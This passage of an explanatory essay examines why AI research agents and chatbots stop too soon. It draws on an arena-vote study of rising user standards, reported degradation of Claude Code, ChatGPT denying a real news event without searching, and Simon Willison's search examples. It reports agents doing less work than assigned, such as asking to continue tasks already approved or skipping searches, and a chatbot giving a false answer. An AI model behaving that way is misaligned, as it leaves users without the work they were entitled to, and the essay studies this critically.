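max(*a*, *b*) < *r*

Suppose the two answers deserve scores of 60 and 70. A voter with a threshold of 65 picks the better one, while a voter with a threshold of 75 rejects both. So as voters raise their thresholds, they reject both answers more often, even if they still agree on which is better.

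The votes followed this pattern, with the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rising by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The overall mean was 17.1%. The stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed the same throughout 2024, when visitors cast most of the votes. On 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase for every pair.

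The trend also appeared among votes from the same network address, at 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain it. Each month's new voters were also 1.25 points more likely than the previous month's to reject both answers on their first vote. Harder questions are a more plausible explanation, but probably only a partial one. Although Chen and colleagues had no access to the text of the prompts, they found that the trend remained at 1.30 points a month for simple English requests.

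The votes can't show whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws. The difference would matter a great deal for research agents, because users who spot more flaws might begin to notice missing items, while users who only expect more might ask for longer answers and still overlook the gaps.

One of the fixed models in the study was the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the length of its answers changed little over time. This is some evidence against the idea that the GPT-4 complaints arose because the same version gradually wrote less, though ChatGPT may have used a different version or different instructions.

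Users' rising standards don't explain a sudden wave of complaints well. At 1.71 percentage points a month, rejections would rise by about 3.4 points in two months. Among a million users, that would be 34,000 more dissatisfied people, enough to fill a forum with complaints, but they would appear gradually. Higher standards also can't directly change how many files an agent reads, although a more demanding user might interrupt it more often.

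Anthropic's own findings confirm that Claude Code did get worse. Some users may also have become harder to please, as Axios suggests, but the study can't show how many, because its data end before Claude Code existed and it excluded models that search the web.

### Chatbots that don't search, and one that kept going

Some complaints about web search are about chatbots that don't search at all. In January 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about the capture, and ChatGPT denied that it had happened. Wired attributed the denial to the model's training data, which ended in September 2024.

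The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January. This time it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) argues that the training data can't explain the difference, because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The more likely cause is that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

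Not searching was clearly premature stopping. The model's training data were 16 months old, and the question was about a possible recent event. Suppose the model assigned a 5% chance to the event having happened since its training ended, and a search cost one cent. A search that settled the question would be worthwhile for anyone who would lose more than 20 cents from a wrong answer.

The test doesn't show how often this happens. News coverage had grown by 5 January, and OpenAI might have changed how ChatGPT decides to search. A better measure would be to ask the question many times on the same day and count how often the chatbot searched. Perplexity also denied the capture but gave Wired another explanation, that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud. CJR takes this to mean that Perplexity devoted fewer resources to the answer.

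Other users have found chatbots persistent. The programmer Simon Willison describes several examples in *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search* (2025). When asked for the University of Cambridge's legal name, the model already had the right answer but still checked it against official sources, taking 19 seconds in all. When a barista had never heard of the cake pops Willison wanted, the model found them in Starbucks' British allergen guide and explained that some branches don't sell them.

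The model also searched for a plan of vaults cut into a cliff in Exeter. After several rounds, it reported that an archaeological study from 2000 probably contained a plan, that the study was not online, and that a local archive might have a copy. This was a sensible place to stop because the next useful step was to write to the archive.

During this search, the model repeatedly stopped and offered to continue, and Willison said yes. The offers suited him because he was curious and could decide each time whether he wanted more. The Claude Code audit counted similar questions, such as "want me to keep going?", as violations. The Claude Code user had already assigned the whole task and was running many sessions, so each question delayed work he had approved.

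On another occasion, the same model searched too much. Willison asked it to compare two supermarket chains, Aldi and Lidl, and it spent 85 seconds on market shares, price surveys and loyalty schemes before writing ten paragraphs. He had only wanted to know whether one was fancier, but his question hadn't made this clear, so the model had to guess how much detail he wanted. When he asked which was fancier, it answered in six seconds without another search.

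Willison chose his own examples, always selected the slower reasoning model and sometimes told it to dig deep. These examples show that a 2025 chatbot could search persistently, but not that it usually did so for people who kept the default settings.

### What a complaint, a log and a company's report can each establish

A complaint can show that an answer failed a user, especially if it comes with a transcript. Cherny needed only five transcripts to find turns with no reasoning. But complaints are a poor measure of how often agents stop too soon, because people can complain only about failures they notice. Users readily notice when an agent writes half a program or denies that morning's news, but they can easily overlook a country missing from a list, so an agent could make that mistake for months without anyone complaining.

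An outsider can use a log to establish that an agent's behavior changed and to rule out causes that came after the change. They can't tell from the log alone whether the agent should have done more, because it may need fewer searches as it improves. To check whether the agent changed or the user's requests and standards did, a user could save a set of research requests with known complete answers and run them every month. If the agent ran fewer searches and also missed more items, harder requests or higher standards couldn't be the reason.

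Usually only the company can establish the cause, since it knows what it changed and can undo one change at a time. Anthropic did this with its instruction on length, removing lines from the prompt and repeating the tests. It gave no comparable figure for how much the lower effort setting or the bug had hurt users' work. A company also chooses what to investigate and publish, and outsiders can rarely check the result. If the company kept an older version available for blind comparison, users could test some of its claims.
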